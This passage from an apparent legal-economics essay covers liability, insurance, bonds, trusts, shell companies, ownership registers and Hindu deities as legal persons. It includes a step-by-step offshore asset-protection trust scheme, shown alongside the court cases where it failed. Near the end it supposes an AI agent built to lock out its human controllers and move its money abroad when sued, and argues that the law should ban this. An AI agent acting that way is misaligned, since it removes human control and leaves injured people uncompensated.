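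The study measured new firms, not unpaid victims. New workplace safety regulation and two oil shocks in the 1970s may also have changed the balance between large and small firms. *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, similarly found that where workers' exposure to hazardous materials created a legal threat, firms were less likely to keep successive stages of production in house, and small firms produced more. But Ringleb worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

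*Accidents Waiting to Happen* used differences between American states' hazardous waste laws, and changes in those laws over time, to test whether strict liability reduces accidental pollution. It found fewer and less severe releases under strict liability. Small firms may have specialised in riskier work, but their number had not necessarily grown in response to the laws. These findings directly challenge the idea that stricter liability mainly produces companies with too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. However, the reduction in releases appeared only when the regressions allowed for the possibility that states with worse pollution were more likely to adopt strict laws, so it depends on how well the model captures the reasons for passing them.

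### What happened when parents gained protection

The *Bestfoods* ruling of 1998 provided a better test. Before it, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's site. The ruling gave parents new protection in regions where courts had held them liable more readily, and changed little elsewhere. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared the change in toxic emissions at subsidiaries' plants between the two groups of regions, a method called difference-in-differences.

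Emissions rose 5% to 9% more at the plants whose parents gained protection. Production did not change, but the plants spent less on preventing pollution. Akey and Appel found that the less solvent subsidiaries accounted for the rise, which fits Shavell's account of judgment-proof firms. Oren Sussman, an Oxford finance scholar who discussed the paper at a conference, put the fall in one kind of preventive activity at 15% to 17% and called the paper's execution careful (Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*).

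The result calls for some caution because plants report their own emissions, and releasing more chemicals does not necessarily cause a matching increase in illness. Something else might also have changed in the same regions around the same time. In Shavell's model the plant stops taking precautions altogether, whereas real subsidiaries let emissions rise by less than a tenth. Inspectors and concern for reputation probably explain part of the difference, and parent companies already had considerable protection before the ruling.

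### Texas makes drillers buy cover

Oil and gas wells have a predictable final cost, because somebody has to plug them when they stop producing. A small driller can take the oil and then go bankrupt. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy private cover for damage their own assets might not pay for. According to the American Economic Association, the insurers based each driller's price on its safety record and its ability to meet environmental costs.

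Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used Texas's administrative records to measure the law's effects. Drillers had to comply when they next renewed their yearly licences. Their renewals fell in different months, which helps to separate the law's effects from changes in the oil price. Among small firms, environmental outcomes improved substantially and production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower suggests that its harm may have exceeded its value. An earlier version of the paper estimated that about 6% of producers, mostly small ones, exited immediately.

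Stopping can be the right outcome, as it would be for the $5 million plant that stayed open only at its neighbours' expense.

Boomhower's study is the strongest evidence that a funding rule changes conduct, but it covers only one industry in one state. Oilfield pollution also tends to appear sooner than an occupational cancer and is easier to trace to a particular firm. The law both put money behind each driller and gave an outsider a reason to examine the driller's record, and we can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

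The amounts suggest that the examination mattered. Texas required security of $25,000 from an owner with up to ten wells, $50,000 from one with 11 to 99, and $250,000 from one with 100 or more. An owner of 99 wells therefore put up about $500 for each, and an owner of 1,000 wells put up $250. Sums like these would not plug many wells, but requiring them could still drive out a driller whose record was so bad that nobody would back it.

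### Bonds and how drillers outgrow them

Drillers post much of their security as surety bonds. A surety company promises the state that it will pay to plug the wells, up to a fixed sum, if the driller does not. Unlike an ordinary insurer, it can then claim the money back from the driller, so it checks the driller's finances closely before signing and often asks a weak firm for collateral.

The usual failure is that the bond is too small. *Fueling Failure*, a report by the campaign group Public Citizen on the largest oil and gas bankruptcies of 2018 to 2020, found that the companies had bought $281 million in bonds but estimated their own environmental liabilities at $1.6 billion. Another estimate put the cost of cleaning up their 57,000 wells as high as $10.3 billion. That is up to about $180,000 a well, compared with about $4,900 a well in bonds. These companies are not typical drillers,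 but they are relevant because bonds are meant to cover cleanup when a company goes bankrupt.

Owners can also separate the valuable wells from the spent ones, as companies using the Texas two-step separated business from claims. DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting* describes a Texas owner who sold the valuable wells and tried to abandon the rest. The court held that the bankruptcy trustee had to plug the remaining wells whether or not they had earned anything. Such a ruling helps only while the estate has money left. A regulator can prevent the manoeuvre by refusing to approve a sale until the seller has posted a bond for the wells it keeps.

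### Insurance that victims can claim on directly

Governments had given oil-spill victims a way to collect from a shipowner's insurer long before *The Fanti* left cargo owners unable to do so. Under a 1969 convention, since replaced by a 1992 version, any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance up to the convention's cap on liability. A government certifies the insurance, and port officials can ask to see the certificate.

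After a spill, a fishing village can sue the insurer without suing the owner. The insurer can rely on the same cap as the owner. It can refuse to pay if the owner caused the spill deliberately, but not on the ground that the owner is bankrupt. For a tanker of 50,000 tons, the cap is about 33 million special drawing rights, or roughly $44 million at the rate used above for the *Dali*.

Many countries also belong to a fund that pays when the damage exceeds the shipowner's cap or when the owner and insurer cannot pay. Companies that receive oil by sea finance it through a levy. Compensation for one spill, including the shipowner's share, can reach 203 million special drawing rights (about $274 million), and some countries have a further layer above that. If a falsely flagged tanker in the Russian trade polluted a member country's coast, the fund would help, but oil importers would bear the cost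 and the tanker's owner would still escape it.

The United States did not join these conventions. Its Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, requires ships of more than 300 tons to carry a certificate showing that their owners or operators can pay claims up to the Act's limits. Claimants can sue the guarantor directly. The shipowners' mutual insurers refused to provide these guarantees, and in 1994 the industry warned that tankers would stop calling at American ports. New companies formed to sell the guarantees, and the tankers kept coming. The insurers' objection deserved attention, but the market for cover adapted better than they had predicted.

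### When an insurer improves care

Insurance can also make an owner careless if the insurer cannot check the owner's precautions, since someone else pays for the accident. For the plant that risks $100 million of harm, the $0.5 million precaution would cut a fair premium for full cover from $1 million a year to $0.2 million. If the insurer can check that the precaution is in place, the owner installs it and saves $0.8 million in premiums. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the owner saves $0.5 million by doing nothing.

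The amount of cover matters as much. If the law requires $50 million of insurance and the company holds $5 million of its own, the precaution saves $0.4 million in premiums and $0.04 million in the company's own expected losses. Together these savings are still less than the precaution costs. The required policy has to reach $57.5 million for the savings to match the cost. A legislature that sets the requirement too low may make every operator pay premiums without making any of them safer, although accident victims would at least receive the $50 million.

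Inflation also reduces the real value of fixed minimums. Since 1985, federal law has required ordinary interstate trucking firms to carry $750,000 of cover. That figure stayed the same over the next four decades, while prices roughly tripled.

### Minimum capital, bonds and insurance compared

Minimum capital, which the Delaware draft would also require of an AI company, is the simplest rule to write. The owners must put in a set sum when they form the company. European countries relied on such rules for decades, with discouraging results. The sum was the same for a bookshop and a chemical works, and a company could lose it in its first year of trading.

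Founders could also avoid the rule by incorporating in another country. A Danish couple formed an English company to do business in Denmark without putting up the capital that Danish law demanded. In *Centros* (1999) the EU's highest court held that Denmark had to register the company's branch. Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner (2008) found that many more businesses from other EU countries incorporated in Britain after this and later rulings, mainly because of minimum capital requirements and set-up costs at home. In 2008 Germany introduced a type of company that needs only one euro of capital.

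The three devices also cost a newcomer different amounts. Suppose a start-up must be able to pay $10 million, and there is a 1% chance each year that it will have to. Money locked in a deposit earns four percentage points less than it would in the business, a surety charges 2% of the bond, and an insurer charges the expected loss plus 40%. These rates are illustrative.

| Device | Who checks the firm | Yearly cost of $10 million | How owners defeat it |
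|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital, locked in a deposit | A registrar, usually once | $400,000 | Incorporating elsewhere; if the money isn't locked, spending it |
| Surety bond | The surety, which wants its money back | $200,000, plus any collateral | Outgrowing a fixed sum; selling good assets and keeping bad ones |
| Insurance with direct claims | The insurer, at each renewal | $140,000 | Letting cover lapse, false certificates, exclusions in the policy |

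Insurance is the cheapest security against rare accidents because most firms never have one, and their premiums pay for the few that do. It loses that advantage when the cost is nearly certain, as it is for plugging a well, so a bond or deposit suits those costs better. The law should require both kinds of security from a firm that faces both kinds of cost.

All three raise the cost of entry, which is the main objection to them. In Texas, production moved from small firms to larger ones. Where the price reflects a firm's real risk, this shift seems acceptable, since the firms that left had been competing partly by leaving others to bear their costs. But an insurer that knows little about a new activity also charges for that uncertainty, so careful newcomers may pay as much as reckless ones. Established companies can afford this more easily, so they may lobby for higher requirements than safety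 justifies.

### A fund for an AI agent

Several writers have proposed giving AI systems something like a peculium. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, traces the idea to Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo, and objects that making a machine liable is "an empty formality" if it owns nothing. He would keep liability with people and companies and require financial security from them. Heine and Quintavalla are more favourable to a fund with a limit fixed in advance, but accept that liability insurance may also be needed to compensate people who have no contract with the agent. They also warn against taking the analogy too far, since slaves were thinking, feeling human beings.

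If a legislature creates such a fund, two Roman rules are worth copying. The operator's own loans to the agent should rank no higher than anyone else's claims, and preferably below those of injured people, whether or not the operator knew what the agent was doing. Money that the operator withdraws while claims are foreseeable should count as still in the fund. The second rule is more urgent for software, because an agent can move its whole balance in seconds.

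Ulpian's rule for the two shops should not apply to accident victims. Otherwise, an operator could limit its liability as Carlton did with his fleet, by giving each copy of an agent its own small fund. The required cover therefore has to grow with everything that one person or company controls.

Insurers have little accident history from which to price cover for an AI agent, and some will exclude such agents from their policies. New suppliers can appear once the law creates a demand, as they did for the American oil guarantees, though oil spills were far better understood in 1994 than harm by autonomous software is now. A fund paid for by a levy on operators, like the one oil importers pay, could compensate victims when an agent has no valid cover or nobody can find its operator. Careful operators would then pay for careless ones, so the fund would need the power to recover the money from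 whoever was behind the agent.

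## Who stands behind the entity: trusts, shell companies and ownership registers

A compensation fund can recover its money from the person behind an AI agent only if it can find that person. Owners have put property in other people's names for centuries. The oldest device for this is the trust, which English landowners developed partly to avoid paying feudal dues to their lords.

### How a trust divides ownership

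A trust starts when one person, the settlor, transfers property to another, the trustee, who must manage it for the benefit of a third, the beneficiary. Suppose a grandmother transfers a house to her solicitor on trust for her grandson. The solicitor holds the legal title, so he signs the lease and collects the rent. But he must use the rent for the grandson, and a court will make him do so if he refuses.

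In common-law countries a trust is usually not a legal person, so it cannot own property or sue. If a solicitor holds a house in trust for a beneficiary, the solicitor owns the house and sues tenants in his own name. Yet a trust separates assets much as a company does. If the solicitor goes bankrupt, his creditors cannot take the house. The beneficiary's creditors can claim only what the beneficiary is entitled to. Under a discretionary trust, the trustee chooses who among several people receives anything, so a beneficiary is entitled to nothing until the trustee decides to pay him.

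If a loose roof tile injures a passer-by, she sues the solicitor who is the trustee. He must pay her himself and can then take the money back from the trust property, so she can recover her damages as long as he has money. Many Australian family businesses use a trust whose trustee is a company with a few dollars of capital. Creditors can usually take over that company's right to reimbursement and reach the business assets, but the right may fail if the company broke the terms of the trust.

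### Avoiding feudal dues

When a medieval English landholder died, his lord could charge the heir for taking over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord could keep the profits of the land until the child grew up. Landholders avoided both by transferring the land during their lifetimes to a group of friends, who held it "to the use of" the landholder and then of his heirs. When one of the friends died, the others still held the title, and they could add new members to the group. Since the land never passed by inheritance, the lord had nothing to collect.

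The king lost the most, because he was lord of the greatest landholders and owed dues to nobody. Henry VIII's Statute of Uses (1536) moved the legal title from the friends to the beneficiary, who had the use of the land. Heirs therefore owed dues again when a beneficiary died.

Lawyers found gaps in the Statute of Uses (1536). It covered only freehold land, not leases or money, and judges held that it did not apply when trustees had real work to do, such as collecting rents and paying them over. Lawyers also put one use on top of another, giving land to A to the use of B to the use of C. The statute moved the title from A to B and, on the lawyers' reading, had no further effect. Judges in *Tyrrel's Case* (1557) refused to recognise C's interest, but in the seventeenth century the Chancery court began to enforce it. C then had the benefit of the land while B held the title, just as friends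 had held title for landholders before the statute.

By then the dues mattered less. Parliament had let people leave most of their land by will in 1540, and it abolished most of the dues in 1660. Still, the statute is an early example of a rule that described a device by its legal form, which let people avoid the rule by changing the form, even though the king cared about who benefited from the land.

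### An asset-protection trust, step by step

Settlors now use trusts to keep property from people who might win lawsuits against them. A typical offshore version works like this.

1. The settlor transfers money to a trust company in a country that does not enforce foreign judgments. In the Cook Islands, a popular choice, a creditor must sue again locally, within a short deadline, and prove beyond reasonable doubt that the settlor meant to defraud that creditor.
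2. The settlor is a beneficiary, and often also a co-trustee or "protector", someone with power to oversee and replace the trustees.
3. The trust deed contains a duress clause. If a court tries to take the money, any trustee within that court's reach automatically loses office, which leaves the foreign trustee in sole charge.
4. When a court orders the settlor to bring the money home, the settlor asks the foreign trustee to send it. The trustee refuses, and the settlor tells the judge that obeying is impossible.

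Denyse and Michael Anderson set up such a trust in July 1995. According to the Ninth Circuit's *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), from 1997 their company sold investors shares in the profits of late-night television commercials for products such as a talking pet tag. The business behind the commercials was paying early investors with later investors' money. The Andersons' company may have raised $13 million or more and kept about $6.3 million in commissions.

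In April 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, obtained a court order requiring the couple to bring their foreign assets home. They faxed the Cook Islands trustee to ask for the money. The trustee replied that the order was an event of duress, removed them as co-trustees and refused to send the money.

The FTC then showed that the Andersons were also the trust's protectors. Under the deed, a protector could settle in writing whether an event of duress had happened, so the Andersons could have ended the duress themselves. They immediately tried to resign as protectors, which the judges took as a sign that they knew how important the power was. They had also taken more than $1 million out of the trust to pay their taxes. The trial judge jailed them in June 1998 and released them in December, still in contempt of court. The appeals court upheld the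 contempt finding.

The judges doubted that people could use impossibility as a defence when they had caused it themselves, but left the question open. In 2002 another federal appeals court ruled that they could not, in the case of an options trader named Lawrence who had put his money in a trust in Mauritius. Lawrence spent more than six years in jail without returning the money.

Jailing settlors does not by itself compensate anyone. According to Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis*, the $26.6 million judgment against the Andersons still stands, and the FTC's separate lawsuit in the Cook Islands ended in 2002 when the trustee handed over $1.2 million, less than 5% of the judgment.

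Advisers had already worked out how to avoid the Andersons' mistake. One article that the judges quoted recommended giving protectors only veto powers and making even those subject to the duress clause. Courts would find it harder to compel a settlor who follows this advice, but the settlor has to trust a distant company with the money.

Such trusts are no longer only offshore. Alaska and Delaware began to allow a version in 1997, and other American states followed. Delaware makes an exception for people the settlor injured before moving the property into the trust, but not for people injured afterwards, although they had no more chance to bargain than the earlier victims.

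### Pugachev's London house

Sergei Pugachev founded Mezhprom Bank, a large private Russian bank that collapsed in 2010. He left Russia in January 2011, just after the authorities opened a criminal investigation. According to the High Court's *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others* (2017), that December he put Old Battersea House, his family's London home, bought for £12 million, into a New Zealand trust. Four more trusts followed, and the five received more than $95 million in assets in total. The bank's liquidator claimed that he owed the bank over $1 billion. Pugachev said he was the victim, because the Russian state had seized his businesses.

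The trust deeds named Pugachev as one of several possible beneficiaries and as protector. The trustees needed his consent to pay anyone or to change the investments, and he could dismiss them without giving a reason. If a court forced him to act, his powers passed to his son.

Mr Justice Birss ruled for the liquidator in October 2017. Bedell Cristin's *Sham trusts, the High Court and Putin's banker* summarises his reasoning. Pugachev could use his powers for his own benefit, for example by replacing a trustee who refused to give him the property, so in substance he had never given it up. The judge called the transfer of powers to the son "an attempt to make the trust judgment proof". He also held that the trusts were shams, in case his reading of the deeds was wrong. He found that Pugachev had meant to hide his control and that the New Zealand solicitor who drafted the deeds had simply done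 as he was told.

*An offshore perspective on the true effect of Mr Pugachev's trusts*, an offshore lawyer's article on Mondaq, disputes the first ground. It points out that Pugachev had kept no power to cancel the trusts. If he had quarrelled with his partner and demanded the house back, a trustee could have refused. A replacement trustee would have owed the same duties to the children, who could have gone to court. The article also argues that a parent might want these powers for an innocent reason, to make sure the trustees kept the house for the family.

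The criticism is a reasonable account of what the deeds allowed. But it depends on the children suing their father or his chosen trustee, and creditors have little reason to wait for that. The finding of a sham is based on evidence of how people behaved, so the criticism does not undermine it.

The case is extreme, and Bedell Cristin notes that such claims remain hard to prove. It adds that an English ruling might achieve little in Guernsey and other offshore centres, whose "firewall" laws reserve disputes about local trusts for local courts. Pugachev's creditors had an advantage over the Andersons' victims because some of the most valuable property was in London.

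### A company that nobody owns

A charitable trust can also be used to create a company with no owner in the ordinary sense. Suppose a bank wants to sell £1 billion of mortgages to investors, who want to be paid even if the bank fails. The buyer must therefore be a company the bank does not own.

A bank can sell mortgages to what lawyers call an orphan company. A corporate services firm forms the company with a tiny amount of share capital, holds the shares on trust for a charity, and supplies the directors. The company issues bonds to investors and uses the money to buy the mortgages. Contracts fix in advance almost everything it will do, and any surplus goes back to the bank as fees or interest, so the company pays little or nothing in dividends. Once the investors are repaid, the company closes and the charity receives a small sum.

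Northern Rock, a British bank that nearly collapsed in 2007, financed much of its lending through an arrangement of this kind called Granite. Granite's documents named a charity that helped people with Down's syndrome in north-east England. The charity said it had received no money from Granite and had not known of its role.

The investors in an orphan company choose to lend to it and can read the contracts, so the arrangement does them no obvious harm. The problem would arise if such a company injured a stranger. Its shareholder would be a trustee with no stake in the business, and the charity would have neither control nor profit. The bank that received the surplus would own no shares, so a rule that identified owners from the share register would miss it.

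### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company is a company with no real business of its own. Most are legal and useful, for instance to hold shares in other companies. Firms called corporate service providers sell them, often within days and for a few hundred dollars. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, requires countries to make sure authorities can identify a company's beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it.

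In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether sellers followed this rule. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 sellers in 182 countries. Each email requested a confidential company and asked what identification the seller would need. They used false names, bought nothing and deleted details that could identify the sellers.

They assigned the emails at random, as in a clinical trial. The basic version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. In another, the consultant lived in a country known for corruption and worked on government contracts. A third came from a citizen of a country associated with terrorism who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Other versions mentioned the FATF rule, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

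The researchers counted a provider as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document. Of the providers that replied, 48% asked for less than that and 22% asked for no identification at all.

The customer's apparent risk made little difference. In the international sample, 8.9% of the emails suggesting corruption brought an offer of an anonymous company, compared with 8.7% of the basic emails. Providers were less likely to ask customers who appeared corrupt for certified identification. However, apparent links to terrorism reduced anonymous offers to 5.4%.

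Findley and colleagues conclude that some providers can be bribed, because fewer providers asked for certified documents when the customer offered to pay extra. Their table supports a weaker conclusion, since more providers failed to reply and offers of anonymous companies also fell, from 8.7% to 6.0%, though this drop was not statistically significant. In the United States, mentioning the tax authority reduced anonymous offers from 11.1% to 7.6%, while mentioning the FATF rule alone had no clear effect.

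### Why tax havens did better

Providers in tax havens followed the rules on identifying customers far more often than providers in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analyses the part of the experiment in which all the customers came from low-risk countries, with 1,639 providers in 176 countries. The table combines its results with those of the larger report.

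| | Tax havens | Developing countries | Rich (OECD) countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average emails per offer of an anonymous company | 25 | 12 | 8 |
| Emails for a 95% chance of at least one offer | 74 | 35 | 22 |
| Emails answered with a demand for certified identification | 36.5% | 9.6% | 13.3% |
| Emails that got no reply | 33.5% | 55.5% | 46.6% |

If a share *p* of emails brings an offer of an anonymous company and providers decide independently, a customer needs 1/*p* emails on average to get an offer, and ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) emails for a 95% chance of at least one. Even in tax havens, a patient person could therefore expect to succeed with a few days of emailing. A customer who does not care where the company is needs only one lax provider.

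American providers did especially badly. Among those in the separate American sample that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, and only 10 of the 1,722 providers asked for certified documents. Most American providers never answered, but this was probably not caution, because more than nine in ten of the silent firms also ignored a harmless question from the researchers.

The likely explanation is regulation of the firms that sell companies. The United States did not license or inspect these firms. Tax havens have reason to supervise them, because they earn much of their income from incorporation and are vulnerable to international blacklists. Findley and colleagues note that several places that regulated providers had near-perfect compliance records. They also argue that rich countries lacked the will to enforce the rules, since poorer countries provided fewer anonymous companies despite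 having less money to spend on enforcement.

Countries' formal rules were a poor guide to what firms did. Allred and colleagues found that the FATF's grades for countries' company transparency explained less than 4% of the variation in how providers behaved.

The researchers found the providers mostly through internet searches, so the study probably missed discreet firms that are less careful. They also stopped before buying anything, but in an earlier study one of them had dealt with 45 providers up to the final step, and none changed its demands along the way. The experiment is good evidence of how easily someone can get an anonymous company, but not of how many buyers use one to avoid a debt.

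### A second round

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new transparency rules. Offers of anonymous shell companies rose slightly, from 8.7% of emails to 10%, and demands for certified identification fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Some providers had closed and the new search found others, so the apparent decline in compliance may come from the change in the sample, but it is much harder to read the figures as an improvement.

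A shell company usually needs a bank account, so banks might catch what the sellers miss. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed real shell companies with different levels of apparent risk and used them to apply for accounts at banks around the world. The banks hardly distinguished between risky and harmless customers, and they responded just as little to the amount of money on offer. The researchers suspect that bank staff were following routines instead of weighing each case.

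### What leaked files can and cannot show

Journalists have learned much about hidden owners from leaked records. In 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) organised the reporting on the Panama Papers, which came from one law firm, Mossack Fonseca. For the Pandora Papers in 2021, it had about 11.9 million files from 14 service providers and identified more than 330 politicians and officials in them.

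Such files contain evidence that courts rarely see, including passports, clients' instructions and emails about which name to put on a form. They can prove who controlled a company, and tax authorities have used them to recover more than a billion dollars.

Leaks, like famous lawsuits, are weak evidence of how common evasion is. The fourteen providers are a small part of the industry, and they are included only because someone took their files. The reporters searched for politicians, so the number they found depends on the search as well as on who the clients were. Owning an offshore company is usually legal, and a file may not show whether the owner declared it.

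Researchers can learn more from leaks by matching them to complete records. Annette Alstadsæter, Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman (2019) compared leaked lists from Mossack Fonseca and HSBC's Swiss bank with Scandinavian tax and wealth data. They estimated that the richest 0.01% of households evaded about a quarter of the taxes they owed. Nobody has made a similar comparison for injury claims.

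### Registers of beneficial owners

A government can instead require every company to report its beneficial owner to a register. Britain opened a public one in 2016. It covers anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or who has significant control in some other way.

The threshold is easy to avoid. If four partners hold exactly 25% each, none of them has to register because of their shares alone, although they might if they act together. If nobody can identify a company's owner, European Union rules fall back on listing a senior manager. For trusts, EU law treats the settlor, trustees, protector and beneficiaries all as beneficial owners, so nobody has to guess who really owns the property. Pugachev would have been listed in three of these roles.

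Britain's larger mistake was to publish what companies reported without checking it. Findley, Gullo and colleagues found an entry for a "Mr Jesus Christ" living in "Heaven". Parliament changed the law in 2023, and since November 2025 new directors and controlling owners have had to verify their identity, while existing ones had a further year. Verification still doesn't reveal the real owner if a nominee lies about acting for someone else, but the nominee is then a real person whom the authorities can prosecute.

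The United States created an ownership register and then exempted most companies from it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021, and from January 2024 it required more than 30 million small companies to name their beneficial owners in a confidential Treasury database. Business groups sued, and courts suspended and revived the requirement several times. In March 2025 the Treasury issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state must still report, and they do not have to name American owners.

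The exemption depends on where a company was formed, so it covers a Delaware company owned by a foreigner. Foreign customers in the experiment could easily get this kind of company. A federal appeals court upheld the Act in December 2025, so a later administration could restore the duty without new legislation.

### The case for keeping registers closed

In 2018 the European Union required its members to let anyone look up companies' beneficial owners. Two challenges to Luxembourg's register reached the EU's highest court. One came from a businessman who said he often travelled to unstable countries, where publication would put him at risk of kidnapping and violence.

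On 22 November 2022 the EU Court of Justice struck down the rule giving the general public access to ownership registers. It held that the intrusion on private life was neither limited to what was strictly necessary nor proportionate (*Anti-money-laundering directive*, 2022). The judges were concerned that anyone, for any reason, could piece together a stranger's wealth and investments, and that nobody could take the information back once people had copied it. Several countries closed their public registers within days.

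This argument also applies to people who are not very rich. The owner of a small company may be hiding from a violent former partner, or may belong to a persecuted minority whose government reads foreign registers. People also sometimes hide assets from courts that would not treat them fairly. Pugachev's complaint about the Russian state raises this possibility, even though the English judge did not believe his account of the trusts.

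The usual reply is that journalists and campaigners find things that officials miss, and that a company can fairly give up some secrecy in return for the public privilege of limited liability. The court accepted part of this and said that the press and organisations fighting money laundering had a legitimate interest in the data. A 2024 directive puts that compromise into law, and EU countries had until July 2026 to apply it. Those presumed to have an interest include journalists, campaign groups and people about to do business with a company. Others have to show an interest in preventing money laundering or related crimes.

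An accident victim who wants to know whom to sue may not qualify for access. The privacy objection is weakest in that case, because the victim only needs to know who controls one company, for a single claim. A register could stay closed to the public and still release the controller's identity to anyone with a credible claim of injury, perhaps through a judge. Tracing the companies behind falsely flagged tankers after a spill would require the same access.

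### Finding the person behind an AI agent

A legislature that creates companies for AI agents has to decide who counts as the person behind each company. Orphan companies show that shareholding is a poor test. The judges in the Anderson and Pugachev cases looked at practical powers, such as replacing the trustee or taking money out. For an AI agent, the equivalent powers are changing its instructions, replacing the model it runs on, withdrawing its funds and switching it off. Anyone who holds one of these powers, or who regularly receives the profits, should have to register.

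The European fallback of naming a senior manager would fail for a company whose manager is software. A better fallback is to make the firm that formed the company responsible for it until a verified person is on file. This gives the firm a reason to ask for a passport, and the experiment suggests that telling it the rule is not enough. A state could keep the records confidential, as the Delaware draft would for some of them, as long as injured people can get the name.

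An operator could also copy the duress clause by building an agent that locks out its human controllers and moves its money abroad as soon as someone files a lawsuit. The operator could then tell a judge that it can no longer comply. The Lawrence ruling rightly rejected that defence, but the jail term recovered no money. A law for AI companies should therefore ban such lockouts from the start and keep the required deposit or insurance outside the agent's control.

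## Which people act for the entity: temple deities and rivers

The owners of a shell company may hide that they control it, but a temple deity or a river has no one to act for it until the law appoints a guardian who can sign leases and hire lawyers. The guardian may use the post for his own benefit, or may be honest but have no money to do the job.

### How a deity owns land

Hindu donors have long given land to deities to pay for their worship. Once priests have consecrated an image of the deity, Indian courts treat the deity as a legal person that owns the gift. A manager called the shebait collects the rents, pays the priests and goes to court on the deity's behalf. Unlike an English trustee, the shebait does not own the managed property, but often has a personal stake because the post usually passes to the founder's heirs and may come with a house.

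The Privy Council in London, then the final court of appeal for British India, gave the leading statement of the rule. In *Pramatha Nath Mullick vs Pradyumna Kumar Mullick*, Lord Shaw (1925) called a Hindu idol a "juristic entity" that can sue and be sued, and compared its manager, or shebait, to someone who runs an estate for a child heir. Mutty Lal Mullick, a wealthy man in Calcutta, had set up the idol in his house before he died in 1846. In 1888 his adopted son Jadulal gave a building for its worship and forbade anyone to move the idol until the family had provided another at least as valuable. Jadulal's heirs later took yearly turns as shebait. In 1917 one of them wanted to take the idol to his own house for his year, as he had done before, and a relative who shared the post objected.

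In the lower court, a lawyer had argued that the idol was Jadulal's property. When the judges pressed him, he said that Jadulal could have thrown it into the river. The Privy Council rejected this and held that the idol's will decided where it should live, as long as the shebait who expressed that will respected the family's worship. But it also noticed that nobody in the case was speaking for the idol, because each shebait was defending his own rights. It sent the case back and advised the court to appoint a "disinterested next friend", someone with no stake in the dispute, to represent the idol. It also wanted the women of the family to join the case, since they could worship but had no share in the management.

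In *Bishwanath v. Sri Thakur Radha Ballabhji* (1967), India's Supreme Court let an ordinary worshipper sue as next friend, in a deity's name, to recover land that its manager had improperly sold. Worshippers can therefore check a dishonest manager, but only if one of them finds out about the sale and pays for a lawsuit.

### The deity's income tax

Ram Kristo Naskar of Calcutta made a will in 1899 that left property to two deities and named his two adopted sons as shebaits. The sons could live in the house, but they had to spend the income on repairs and worship and save any surplus for festivals. For many years the tax office taxed them as trustees. When it assessed them for 1950–51 and 1951–52, they successfully objected that the will had never created a trust. This argument had become useful in May 1950, when the Calcutta High Court held that private religious endowments had lost their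 tax exemption only if the donor had used a trust in the English form.

The tax office then assessed the deities as individuals and sent the bills to the shebaits. The shebaits replied that a deity was not an individual, and that the section on taxing managers covered only those appointed by a court, while they had been appointed under a will. The tax tribunal agreed that the assessments were invalid. On this reasoning, the rents belonged to a person whom the tax office had no means of taxing.

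Mukharji (1963), in *Commissioner Of Income Tax vs Jogendra Nath Naskar And Anr*, began the High Court's judgment by remarking that India's gods were being "criticised as tax-dodgers", while the real culprits were said to be the shebaits. He thought a shebait appointed by a will was enough like a trustee for the statute to apply to him. In support, he cited an English judge's description of income tax as "taxing the profits where they are found", in the hands of whoever receives and controls them.

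The Supreme Court upheld the tax on a broader ground. In *Yogendra Nath Naskar vs Commissioner Of Income-Tax, Calcutta*, Justice Ramaswami (1969) reasoned that the legal person is the idol as a symbol of the donor's religious purpose. He said no supernatural being can be a person in law, and neither is the block of stone or metal. He saw no reason why an idol that can own land and sue for rent should not pay tax.

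The shebaits hid nothing and argued in open court that the deity's unusual status put its income outside the statute, and for a few years this worked. They gained less than William Carlton did from his taxi companies, because the money was mostly for worship. Still, the case is a documented attempt to use a legal person's novelty to avoid an obligation that its managers had previously met.

### Seventeen deities and 2,000 acres

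After independence, Indian states limited how much farmland one holder could keep, and took the surplus to distribute to people with little or no land. Since each deity is a separate legal person, someone who managed land for several deities could claim a separate allowance for each.

According to Chief Justice Sandhawalia (1984), in *Mahanth Dhansukh Giri And Ors. vs State Of Bihar And Ors*, the monastery at Bodh Gaya in Bihar owned more than 2,000 acres. In January 1970 its head, the mahanth, signed a deed that divided the land among 17 deities. He signed once for himself and once for the deities, then filed 17 returns under Bihar's land ceiling law. The first official to examine the returns found no surplus land, but the state government decided that a single trust owned everything and could have only one allowance. The monastery kept 100 acres, 75 of them under special exemptions, and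 officials declared about 1,897 acres surplus. If the other 25 acres represented one ordinary allowance, 17 allowances would have come to 425 acres.

Officials had good reasons for suspicion. A trust deed of 1932 covered the same land and did not mention the 17 deities. In 1953 another mahanth had sued to claim all the monastery's land as his personal property, and he had lost. The mahanth of 1970 denied that he meant to defeat any law, but a member of Bihar's Board of Revenue wrote that the state's accusation of evasion "cannot be easily dismissed". In the Patna High Court, Sandhawalia accepted the officials' finding that the land belonged to the monastery, so he did not decide how many allowances 17 real owners would have received. He made no finding of his own about the mahanth's motive.

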